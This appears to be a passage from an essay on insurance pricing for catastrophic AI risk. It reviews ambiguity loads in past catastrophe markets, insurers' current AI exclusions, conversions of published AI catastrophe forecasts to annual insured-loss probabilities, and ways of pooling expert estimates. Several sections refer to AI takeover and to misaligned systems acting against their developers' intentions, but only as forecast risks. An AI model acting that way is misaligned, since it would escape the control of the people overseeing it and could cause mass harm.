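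Froot also describes a 1996 deal in which National Indemnity, part of Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, agreed to reinsure the California Earthquake Authority for up to $1.05 billion over four years. The average yearly premium was 10.75% of the limit, or 6.3 times the modelled figure of 1.7%. When Berkshire announced the contract, its market value rose by almost $300 million more than the general movement in share prices would explain. Shareholders evidently thought the premium more than paid for the risk, including any doubt about the earthquake model.

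In a later version of the study, Froot (2001) considered eight explanations for high reinsurance prices and found limits on the supply of capital and the market power of reinsurers the most convincing. Bantwal and Kunreuther's *A Cat Bond Premium Puzzle?* (2000) gives more weight to psychology. Catastrophe bonds paid considerably more than comparable corporate debt, and the article suggests that ambiguity aversion, loss aversion and the effort of learning about a new product put investment managers off.

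Price changes after the 2005 hurricanes help separate these explanations. Froot (2007) compared multiples before and after Hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma for cover that pays once a US disaster passes a given size.

| Disaster and trigger | Expected loss | Multiple, 2005 | Multiple, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane, $50 billion | 2.5% | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Hurricane, $30 billion | 4.9% | 1.0 | 5.1 |
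| Hurricane, $20 billion | 8.1% | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Earthquake, $20 billion | 3.2% | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Earthquake, $15 billion | 4.3% | 1.7 | 3.5 |

Earthquake multiples doubled, although the storms provided no new information about earthquake risk. Scarce capital is the natural explanation, and ambiguity aversion alone cannot account for the change. Hurricane multiples rose about three- to fivefold. If scarcity doubled those too, a further factor of about 1.4 to 2.5 remains to be explained. New distrust of hurricane models could account for some of it. So could a higher estimate of the hurricane risk itself, because the expected losses in the table come from the standard models, and investors may have used their own estimates instead.

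Other studies support the emphasis on capital without ruling out ambiguity. Froot and O'Connell (1999), in *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance*, used 25 years of contracts and found that the supply of capital explained prices after a disaster better than changes in expected losses did. Gürtler, Hibbeln and Winkelvos (2016), in *The Impact of the Financial Crisis and Natural Catastrophes on CAT Bonds*, found that after catastrophes investors mainly charged more for each unit of modelled expected loss. Either less trust in the models or less money to invest would explain this.

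High prices could also mean that investors think the modelled losses are too low. Tomunen (2021) found that actual bond losses had been very close to the modelled ones, though the margin of error was large because few bonds suffer a loss.

In a study for the World Bank, Morton Lane and Olivier Mahul used about 250 bonds to estimate the typical multiple of expected loss. The long-run multiple was 2.69, or 2.33 after adjusting for the market cycle, according to StrategicRISK's *Market-based catastrophe risk price found to be 2.69 times the expected loss*. Multiples were much higher for perils where insurers have the most at stake, such as US windstorms. US windstorms are among the best-studied catastrophes, so their higher multiples fit a charge for capital better than a charge for ambiguity. A multiple of two or three for an AI policy would therefore be ordinary for a catastrophe, even if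 experts agreed about the probability.

### Terrorism cover after September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars had not changed this. The 2001 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. This account comes from *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a review of how insurers have priced terrorism, nuclear accidents, pandemics and cyber attacks. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that insurers price catastrophes competently once they recognise them.

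The best-known example is a quote for Chicago's airports. Knorr (2001), the city's chief financial officer, gave the figures to a Senate committee in *Prepared Statement of Walter K. Knorr*. The city had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of war and terrorism liability cover. After its insurer cancelled the policy, renewal would have cost $6.95 million for $150 million of cover, a 278-fold increase in the price per dollar of cover. The policy covered both O'Hare and Midway, though accounts of the case, including Trout's, often mention only O'Hare.

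Other public bodies received lower quotes. Williams (2001) reported that another airport was offered $100 million of extra war and terrorism cover, and the San Diego Tribune (2002) reported an offer to the Golden Gate Bridge.

| Cover | Yearly premium | Limit | Premium as share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago airports, before the attacks | $125,000 | $750 million | 0.017% |
| Chicago airports, quote after | $6.95 million | $150 million | 4.63% |
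| Another airport, quote after | $572,950 | $100 million | 0.57% |
| Golden Gate Bridge, quote after | $550,000 | $90 million | 0.61% |

Chicago's old premium would pay for one total loss every 6,000 years, and the new one would pay for one every 22 years. Nobody can say how much of the increase was an ambiguity load, because there was no agreed expected loss before or after it. The old price is also a poor baseline, since the insurer had probably given terrorism little thought when setting it.

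The second airport's quote came within weeks of Chicago's, at about an eighth of the rate. O'Hare was a more obvious target, which could explain some of the gap, but doubt about what terrorists would do next affected both airports. Market power also played a part. The bridge's managers could get the terrorism policy only if they also bought a property policy from the same company, which cost $1.2 million a year for only $10 million of cover. They bought property cover from another insurer instead and went without terrorism cover.

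### Nuclear reactors and leaking tanks

The first nuclear insurers dealt with ambiguity largely by limiting how much they covered. Trout reports that US utilities were mostly unwilling to enter the nuclear business without affordable liability insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry it and provided government backing for losses too large for insurers. Insurers pooled their capital so that each risked only a share. After inflation, the maximum cover that American Nuclear Insurers offers has hardly grown since 1957, although its members now keep more of the risk and pass less to reinsurers. Price multiples don't reflect this caution because they measure only the price of the cover offered, not the amount.

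An apparent ambiguity load can turn out to be a better estimate of the risk, as later nuclear premiums show. Trout cites a 1981 study which inferred from premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years, 50 times the official estimate of one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found that the insurers' estimate had been closer to the truth.

There are two reasons to doubt Trout's view that this is evidence of the insurers' foresight. First, premiums also pay for expenses and capital. If the premiums were five times the expected loss, for example, the same prices would imply one accident in 2,000 reactor-years, and Trout does not say whether the 1981 study allowed for these costs. Second, the study appeared two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, so the premiums may have reflected what insurers learned from that accident.

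Insurance for leaking underground tanks seems to allow a more direct comparison, because states and private insurers covered similar risks. Kunreuther and colleagues cite a 1990 estimate that owners paid state funds about 10% of what commercial insurers would charge. If the state charge had equalled the expected loss, the commercial price would have been about 10 times the expected loss, as high as some of the medians in the warranty survey.

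But the state charge was probably too low to use as a measure of expected loss, because taxes on petrol distributors also financed the funds. There was even some risk that a fund could not pay. Commercial insurers also had to worry that customers knew more about their tanks than the insurers did. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that at least a quarter of the 1.5 million regulated tanks were already leaking. Cleanup could cost from $7,500 for a small leak to more than $1 million for a major one. An owner could test a tank for about $1,000, but an insurer who had not seen a test could not tell a sound tank from a leaking one. The tenfold gap therefore combines a subsidy, a charge for missing information and perhaps an ambiguity load.

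### Catastrophes that insurers priced at nothing

Insurers add a load only if they notice the risk. Life insurers had long modelled pandemics, and Trout finds that they came through COVID-19 fairly well. Property insurers took heavy losses on business interruption policies because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them.

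The record on cyber attacks is better, though it is weaker evidence than Trout suggests. In 2017 the NotPetya and WannaCry attacks caused insured losses of about $3 billion and $60 million, respectively. Cyber insurers' claims that year still came to only 32.4% of premiums. Trout treats 40 to 60% as normal, a share below 40% as a sign of overpricing, and one above 90% as a sign of underpricing or bad luck. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes mainly to the pandemic, and then fell. He concludes that insurers have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well overall.

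A few profitable years are not enough evidence that cyber insurers charge enough for catastrophe risk. One estimate cited by Trout puts the insured US loss from a cyber catastrophe expected once in 250 years at $30 billion, which adds about $120 million a year to expected losses. Insurers could leave this out of their prices and still report healthy profits for decades. Low claims in those years also do not prove that premiums contained an ambiguity load. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes also helped keep cyber insurance profitable.

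Some cyber losses also fell on policies that were never meant to cover them. Insurers began to worry about this "silent cyber" exposure after NotPetya, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Lloyd's of London later required property policies either to cover cyber losses explicitly or to exclude them.

### How insurers treat AI now

AI is going through the same change. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re said in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Many older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover losses that the insurer never charged for. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Lockton Re and documents the industry's response.

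More than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. A standard generative AI exclusion that insurers can add to general liability policies took effect in January. W. R. Berkley proposed wording that would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers have only secured the option to exclude AI. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were still spreading through general and professional liability policies.

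CSIS reproduces a table showing whether eight types of corporate insurance cover 14 kinds of AI harm. Of the 112 combinations, 13 are covered, 9 have limited cover and 90 are excluded. These figures overstate the gap in cover, because a company needs only one suitable policy for each harm. For example, liability policies still cover bodily injury caused by AI defects, and cyber policies cover privacy breaches.

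A small specialist market sells AI cover. The insurer CFC added it to seven product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool after evaluating it. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million in cover, while Anthropic agreed to pay one copyright settlement of $1.5 billion from its own funds. These limits may be adequate for a faulty chatbot, but they are far too small for a catastrophe. The ambiguity load can't be calculated from them, because that requires a premium and an expected loss for the same policy.

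Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. They found that insurers are sorting AI risks by type, with some covering chatbot errors and others covering deepfakes or copyright disputes. They consider dependence on a few large models the only truly new problem. If thousands of companies use the same model, one fault could bring thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could bear a very large loss at one company but not "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". His argument is about capital and would hold even if everyone agreed on how likely such a fault was.

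Brokers also complain that insurers cannot see enough of what they are asked to cover. Ed Pocock of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re told Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, that standard AI tests show what a model can do, but insurers need to know how often it fails and whether many customers would suffer the same failure at once. He also warned that insurers without access to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which only selected partners could use, would end up loading for uncertainty. Gallagher Re's report predicts higher premiums, narrower cover or both, according to *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026).

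Data on everyday AI harms is starting to accumulate. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Insurers could eventually use such records to price cover for deepfakes and copyright claims, but the records are little help in estimating the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic or the loss of control over a powerful system.

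### Refusing to quote

An exclusion differs from a very high price because the customer cannot buy the cover even by paying more. When Chicago's insurer declined to renew the policy on a toll bridge in September 2001, it could not quote a new rate and would say only that the rate would rise by more than 30%.

The reinsurers whom Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed tended to refuse a risk if they suspected that information was missing, but to cover it at a higher price if experts disagreed or the risk was merely unfamiliar.

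Suppose two AI developers want the same policy. One has an expected loss of $1 million and will pay up to $2.5 million. The other has an expected loss of $9 million and will pay up to $12 million. An insurer that cannot tell them apart might charge the average expected loss, $5 million. The safer developer would decline, leaving the insurer with $5 million to cover an expected loss of $9 million. Adding a $2 million load would not help, because the $7 million premium would still be less than the remaining buyer's expected loss. If the insurer does not even know how large the riskiest customer's expected loss could be, it may be safest not to sell the policy at all, since a customer's willingness to pay a high price suggests that its risk is high.

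If developers know no more than the insurer, the insurer can charge extra for disagreement among outside experts without causing adverse selection. The higher price may still drive some developers away, but those who stay are no more dangerous than those who leave.

Much of what insurers now say about AI concerns missing information. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, reported by CSIS, most answers were based on opinion instead of data, and insurers often could not tell whether a customer was using AI. Inspections and disclosure would do more to solve that problem than a larger ambiguity load. For catastrophic harm, insurers face both missing information and expert disagreement.

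Refusals also distort the evidence from market prices. If eight insurers refuse a risk and two offer cover at three times the expected loss, the market multiple is three, even though most insurers would not sell at that price. The two sellers may be the least averse to ambiguity or have the lowest estimates of the risk.

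## Making AI catastrophe estimates comparable

Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of thousands. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual figures from less than 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. But some people on such lists mean human extinction and others mean a permanent loss of human control, and the periods they have in mind differ. An insurer needs the probability that one customer causes a loss large enough to trigger the policy during the year it covers. None of the estimates below is of that probability, so the insurer must convert each one before it can tell how far the forecasters really disagree.

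### The main published estimates

The highest recent figure for a single year comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". A week earlier he had told an audience in Toronto that the risk was high within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and that people who wanted to stop them could not.

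The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a large panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the survey of May and June 2026, in which the panel considered a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The institute also puts a similar question to four leading AI models, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports their median answers.

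Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI risk specialists in three rounds in late 2025. Their threshold for catastrophe was much lower, at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The table shows their result for "dangerous capabilities", the risk with the highest probability of catastrophe.

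Three older studies are still widely cited. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated their forecasts. Hadshar summarises the tournament's results on AI. In 2023, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes. In another study that year, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reuses that question.

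| Who answered | Harm caused by AI | Period | Conditions | Stated chance | Yearly chance, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover | One year | World as expected | About 10% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | At least 10% of people die | To end of 2030 | World as expected | 0.47% | 0.11% |
| Panel experts, mid-2026 | More than 10% of people die | To end of 2030 | World as expected | 0.3% | 0.07% |
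| Panel experts, mid-2026 | More than 10% of people die | To end of 2030 | Rapid AI progress | 1% | 0.22% |
| Panel experts, mid-2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | To end of 2050 | World as expected | 62% | 3.9% |
| Risk specialists, late 2025 | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or similar | Five years | No new safeguards | 21.5% | 4.7% |
| Risk specialists, late 2025 | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or similar | Five years | Cost-effective safeguards | 12% | 2.5% |
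| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | None stated | World as expected | 5% | Unknown |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | To 2100 | World as expected | 20% | 0.29% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | To 2100 | World as expected | 0.12% | 0.002% |
| Experts, 2022 | More than 10% of people die | To 2100 | World as expected | 12% | 0.16% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people die | To 2100 | World as expected | 2.13% | 0.03% |

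These estimates are medians, except for Christiano's figure and the specialists' averages. The choice between median and mean matters, because the 2023 AI researchers' estimates had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

Estimates can also change meaning as people repeat them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophe affecting civilisation as a whole at 10–25%. The Forecasting Research Institute describes his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The institute also first reported one of its own results as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress, when its experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. It corrected the wording after a reader objected in the comments on *Introducing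 LEAP*.

### From a horizon to one year

If the risk is the same every year, a probability P over T years implies a yearly probability q:

q = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 10% chance of catastrophe over 74 years, roughly the rest of this century, is equivalent to a constant annual chance of 1 − 0.9^(1/74), or about 0.14%. A 10% chance over three years is equivalent to about 3.5% a year. Two experts who both say "10%" can therefore differ 24-fold on next year's risk. Estimates of 10% by 2100 and 0.43% within three years may imply the same annual risk.

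Constant risk is a poor assumption for AI, because the danger depends on which systems exist and how well people control them, and both are changing quickly. The four AI models gave forecasts for several dates, so we can calculate a separate yearly rate for each period.

| Period | Chance of catastrophe by the end | Yearly rate within the period |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to September 2027 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
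| September 2027 to end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.14% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 6% | 0.29% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 12.3% | 0.14% |

Spreading the 12.3% evenly would give 0.18% a year, which is 18 times the models' forecast for the first year. The 2022 superforecasters also expected most of the risk to come later. They gave a 0.01% chance by 2030 and 0.73% by 2050, so their yearly rate for the 2030s and 2040s was about 30 times the rate before then. But constant risk is a fair approximation for the forecasts of the 2026 panel experts, who gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, or between 0.06% and 0.09% a year throughout.

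The formula can also understate near-term risk. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% but thinks half of that risk falls in the next three years. The yearly chance over those three years is about 1.7%, 12 times the 0.14% from the formula. An insurer should ask experts directly about the policy year, and use the formula only for published estimates when it can't question the expert.

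Old estimates need particular care. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a 2023 survey of AI researchers put the median date for human-level machine intelligence at 2047, 13 years earlier than a similar survey in 2022. Even recent forecasts can become outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, panel experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year the best AI model would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a skilled human 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

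### From a catastrophe to an insured loss

Suppose a policy pays for losses between $1 billion and $2 billion. It pays the same amount whether the damage is $2 billion or $2 trillion. The insurer therefore needs to know how likely losses are to reach $1 billion, and how many of the losses that do would stay below $2 billion.

Estimates of extinction risk have little bearing on the price. Extinction would cause more than $1 billion in losses, but nobody would be left to make a claim. If one expert puts the probability of extinction at 0.001% a year and another puts it at 1%, the insurer can ignore the disagreement as long as they agree about the disasters people would survive. The same is true of an AI takeover that leaves no working courts to enforce the policy. These outcomes matter greatly, but a capped policy cannot compensate for them.

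Estimates for smaller disasters are more useful and much higher. The experts on the 2026 panel gave a 2% chance that by 2050 AI would kill more than 10% of people, but a 62% chance that it would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. They gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough chance of 15.5% by the end of 2031, or about 3% a year, which is more than 40 times the yearly chance of the larger catastrophe.

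But the 62% also covers events that cause 50 deaths and less than $100 billion in losses, so it is not the chance of a $100 billion loss. At an assumed $10 million of liability per death, 50 deaths would cost $500 million, which would not reach the $1 billion layer. Other thresholds equate deaths and money at very different rates. Saeri and colleagues treat a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion. The AI models forecast several levels of harm, one of which is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. An insurer can't convert any of these forecasts into the probability of a $1 billion loss without knowing how forecasters divided their probability between deaths and damage.

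The specialists' 21.5% has further problems. The question, which MIT FutureTech reproduces, asked them to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea who spread the points evenly would have put 20% on catastrophe, so the format may have inflated the result. Some of the harms, such as the collapse of democracy, would not produce an insurance claim. An insurer also cannot add up the risks. The specialists' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe for 18 of the 24 risks. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least about 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated and that nobody estimated the combined chance.

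Estimates for specific harms are closer to what insurers use. The specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21% over five years without new safeguards. The AI models also make separate forecasts for human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. The panel forecast dollar losses only for cybercrime. Americans reported almost $21 billion of these losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if rapidly. These totals combine many separate crimes, including some that don't involve AI, so insurers can't use them to estimate how likely a single attack is to reach a $1 billion layer.

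The US terrorism insurance programme shows how to turn a scenario into an insured loss. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires most insurers in the programme to estimate what they would pay (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). The 2026 scenario combines a plane crash on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced losses of more than $240 billion. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. It would show which disasters would reach a layer and who would pay, but the insurer would still need experts to judge how likely each disaster was.

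Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, combine these parts in a formula for routine mistakes by AI agents. The same arithmetic works for a catastrophe:

expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × average of min(max(S − D, 0), C)

Here p is the probability of a loss, v is the share attributable to the customer's AI, ρ is the share the customer keeps, S is the size of the loss, D is the loss at which the layer starts and C is the most the policy pays. For the $1 billion layer, suppose losses of $0.5 billion, $1.5 billion and $10 billion are equally likely. The policy would pay nothing, $0.5 billion and $1 billion, an average of $0.5 billion. Replacing the $10 billion loss with $10 trillion would not change the average.

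### From all developers to one

The estimates cover AI from any developer, but a policy usually covers only one. If a disaster would come from a single developer's system, the developers' probabilities must add up to the total. With five equally dangerous developers and a total risk of 1% a year, each would have a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. A developer with more capable systems or weaker security should get a larger share.

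The shares can add up to more than the total if several developers could owe money for the same disaster. For example, they might have used the same flawed training method, or a criminal might have used several companies' models. If every disaster led to claims against all five developers, each developer's share would be the full 1%. The shares can also add up to less than the total, because victims may be unable to prove whose model caused the harm. An insurer that divides the total by the number of developers could be wrong by a factor of five or more.

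An insurer that covered the whole industry would largely avoid this problem, because it would need to estimate only the total risk from the developers it insured. Trout recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), for the catastrophic risks of a few major developers. It would still have to exclude disasters caused by developers outside the scheme, and its members would probably argue about how to divide the premium.

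### From the expected world to one without further safeguards

An ordinary forecast already allows for safeguards that companies and governments might add later. That is the right basis for an ordinary premium, since the insurer will pay claims based on what actually happens. But to decide how much to discount the premium for a customer's safeguards, the insurer also needs the probability of a catastrophe without those safeguards.

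If further safeguards arrive with probability s and multiply the risk by r, then:

expected risk = risk without further safeguards × (1 − s + s × r)

The specialists thought cost-effective safeguards would reduce the five-year risk from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, which makes r about 0.56. If the safeguards have a 50% chance of being put in place, an expected risk of 1% implies a risk of about 1.28% without them. This estimate is rough because Saeri and colleagues described the safeguards only briefly, and the specialists may have imagined different ones.

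The pace of AI progress makes a bigger difference. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, panel experts gave a 0.08% chance by 2030 if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, a 12-fold gap. For forecasts to 2050, the gap is fivefold. Christiano's estimate is also conditional. He told Patel that the risk would be "significantly more" than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions.

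### The disagreement that remains

Some large disagreements mostly disappear after conversion. The specialists' 21.5% is about 70 times the panel experts' 0.3% for roughly the same period, to 2030, but the panel experts' figure is for an event with about 800 times as many deaths. For a smaller event of 50 deaths or $100 billion, the panel experts' rough figure is 15.5% by 2031, which is much closer to the specialists'. The two events still differ, because 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million and the specialists also counted harms without a price.

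The 2023 debate shows the same effect within one set of participants. The worried participants put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, a 167-fold gap. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, their medians were 32% and 1%. The two groups gave a 40% and a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, such as by causing a major fall in population. The sceptics accepted that AI could be very harmful but expected the harm to be less extreme or to come later.

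Even the gap between experts and superforecasters may not matter much to an insurer. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters', and their estimate for 2100 was almost six times as high. On the smaller event in 2026, the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts, at 70% against 62%, while the public's estimate was 35%.

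Other disagreements are far too large to blame on wording. If half of all AI takeovers would kill at least 10% of people, Christiano's 10% chance of takeover becomes a 5% chance of that many deaths in the coming year. That is roughly 70 times the panel experts' estimate of about 0.07% and 500 times the AI models' 0.01%.

Timing probably explains much of the gap between Christiano and the panel. He sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. The panel experts gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms skilled professionals at non-physical work) exists. If so, they saw a one-in-four chance of its arriving by 2039. Multiplying these gives 20% by 2039, or about 1.6% a year, a twentieth of Christiano's figure. The rest of the gap, a factor of only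 about four, would then reflect different views of how dangerous such systems would be once they exist. This comparison is crude because superintelligence is a higher bar than the panel's definition. Still, new evidence can settle a dispute about timing fairly quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano has already pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month.

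Forecasters also disagree about how society reacts to danger. In their written reasons, some panel members expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity. This is reassuring about extinction but not for insurers, because the smaller disasters could themselves cause losses that reach the layer. Debate did little to bring the two groups in the 2023 study closer together, and one of the best short-term tests they could devise would be expected to close only about one percentage point of their 20-point gap.

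The disagreement of 2022 was largely about AI. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the superforecasters put it at 9%. Subtracting their AI estimates leaves about 8% and 7%. Subtracting medians is only a rough calculation, but it suggests that the experts were not much more pessimistic about other risks.

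Estimates also depend on who is asked. People at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered almost the same question as the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, but their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. Some of that difference may come from two years of AI progress, but the audience had also chosen to attend. Saeri and colleagues let specialists nominate themselves and rate only the risks they knew best, which may have favoured people who were already worried. The median expert's estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 12% in the 2022 tournament to 5% on the 2026 panel. AI progress cannot explain that fall, and a different mix of experts is a likelier reason.

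Individual forecasters are also unsure of their own estimates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts across all the panel's questions came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. An insurer who looks only at the spread of medians sees the conflict between experts but misses the imprecision in each expert's forecast.

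Agreement can be misleading when forecasters rely on the same information. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reports that each of the four AI models does its own web research, but they can all read the same pages, including the human panel's published forecasts. The specialists saw one another's ratings between rounds. If the AI models have copied the panel's estimate, an insurer who treats the two as independent evidence counts the same opinion twice.

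## Combining estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

Suppose four experts agree on what counts as a claim, which policy they are judging and which year it covers, but put the probability of a claim at 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The policy pays $100 million if there is a claim and nothing otherwise. To calculate the expected loss, the insurer has to combine the four probabilities into one, which statisticians call pooling.

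| Rule | Combined probability | Expected loss | Expected loss plus a 25% load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 2.78% | $2.78 million | $3.47 million |
| Median | 0.55% | $550,000 | $690,000 |
| Linear pooling without the highest estimate | 0.37% | $370,000 | $460,000 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.32% | $320,000 | $400,000 |

Linear pooling takes the arithmetic mean and geometric pooling the geometric mean. With weights w that add up to 1, the formulas are:

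linear: p = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ

geometric: p/(1 − p) = [p₁/(1 − p₁)]^w₁ × … × [pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^wₙ

The geometric formula uses odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. For rare events, using odds instead of probabilities makes little difference. The geometric mean of the four probabilities is 0.316%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds and converting it back to a probability gives 0.325%.

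The highest estimate accounts for 90% of the linear result, because it contributes 10 of the 11.11 percentage points that the insurer adds up and divides by four. If the other three experts had answered zero, the result would fall only to 2.5%. If the insurer dropped the expert who said 10%, the result would fall to 0.37%.

### Why expected loss calls for the arithmetic mean

Suppose the insurer treats each expert as a hypothesis, so that one of the four is right and w is the chance that it is a given expert. If the policy pays L, then:

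expected loss = w₁ × p₁ × L + … + wₙ × pₙ × L = L × (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ)

The part in brackets is the linear pool. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) derive when various pooling rules give the correct probability. They show that averaging is correct when the doubt is about which expert or model applies. Dietz and Niehörster also use the mean across models as the expected loss.

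Suppose an insurer sells one $1 million policy against each of 1,000 unrelated hazards. The four experts split the same way on every hazard, and each is right about a different quarter of them. The insurer should expect about 28 claims a year, costing $28 million. Premiums based on the geometric pool would bring in $3.2 million, and premiums based on the median would bring in $5.5 million.

The same reasoning applies to a single expert's estimate. Someone who gives equal weight to 0.01% and 1% should report the mean, 0.505%, to an insurer, although 0.1% may feel like the natural middle. Surveys have this problem too, because they usually publish medians. An insurer who used the median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers would have priced with a probability less than a third of the linear pool's.

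The argument also holds with unequal weights. If the insurer gives the 10% expert only a 5% chance of being right and divides the rest equally among the others, the weighted average is 0.85%. With a 1% chance, it is 0.47%. The geometric pool, at 0.32%, is lower than the average the insurer would get by ignoring that expert.

An insurer might instead treat each expert's figure as a rough estimate of one true probability, as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, rather than as a rival hypothesis. The geometric mean, 0.32%, is then a sensible estimate of the middle of the plausible range. But the expected loss depends on the average over that range, which is higher because the true probability can be much further above 0.32% than below it. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average for four estimates this far apart is roughly 1%, about a third of the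 linear pool and three times the geometric mean. The appropriate estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the insurer regards the 10% figure as a serious possibility or a bad measurement.

### A higher average is not an ambiguity load

Using the linear pool instead of the geometric pool multiplies the expected loss by almost nine, while the "Conf factor" of 1.25 adds 25%. The choice of pooling rule can therefore change the premium far more than an explicit ambiguity load.

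The ninefold increase comes from averaging the experts' estimates, so it is not itself an ambiguity load. A known risk of 2.78% would have the same expected loss, and an insurer with no aversion to ambiguity would use that figure if it gave the experts equal weight. Averaging could also account for most of the apparent load in the 2011 experiment.

An insurer can also make the opposite mistake. If it multiplies the geometric pool by five, it may believe that the price includes a very cautious load, but that price, $1.6 million, is well below the expected loss under equal weights.

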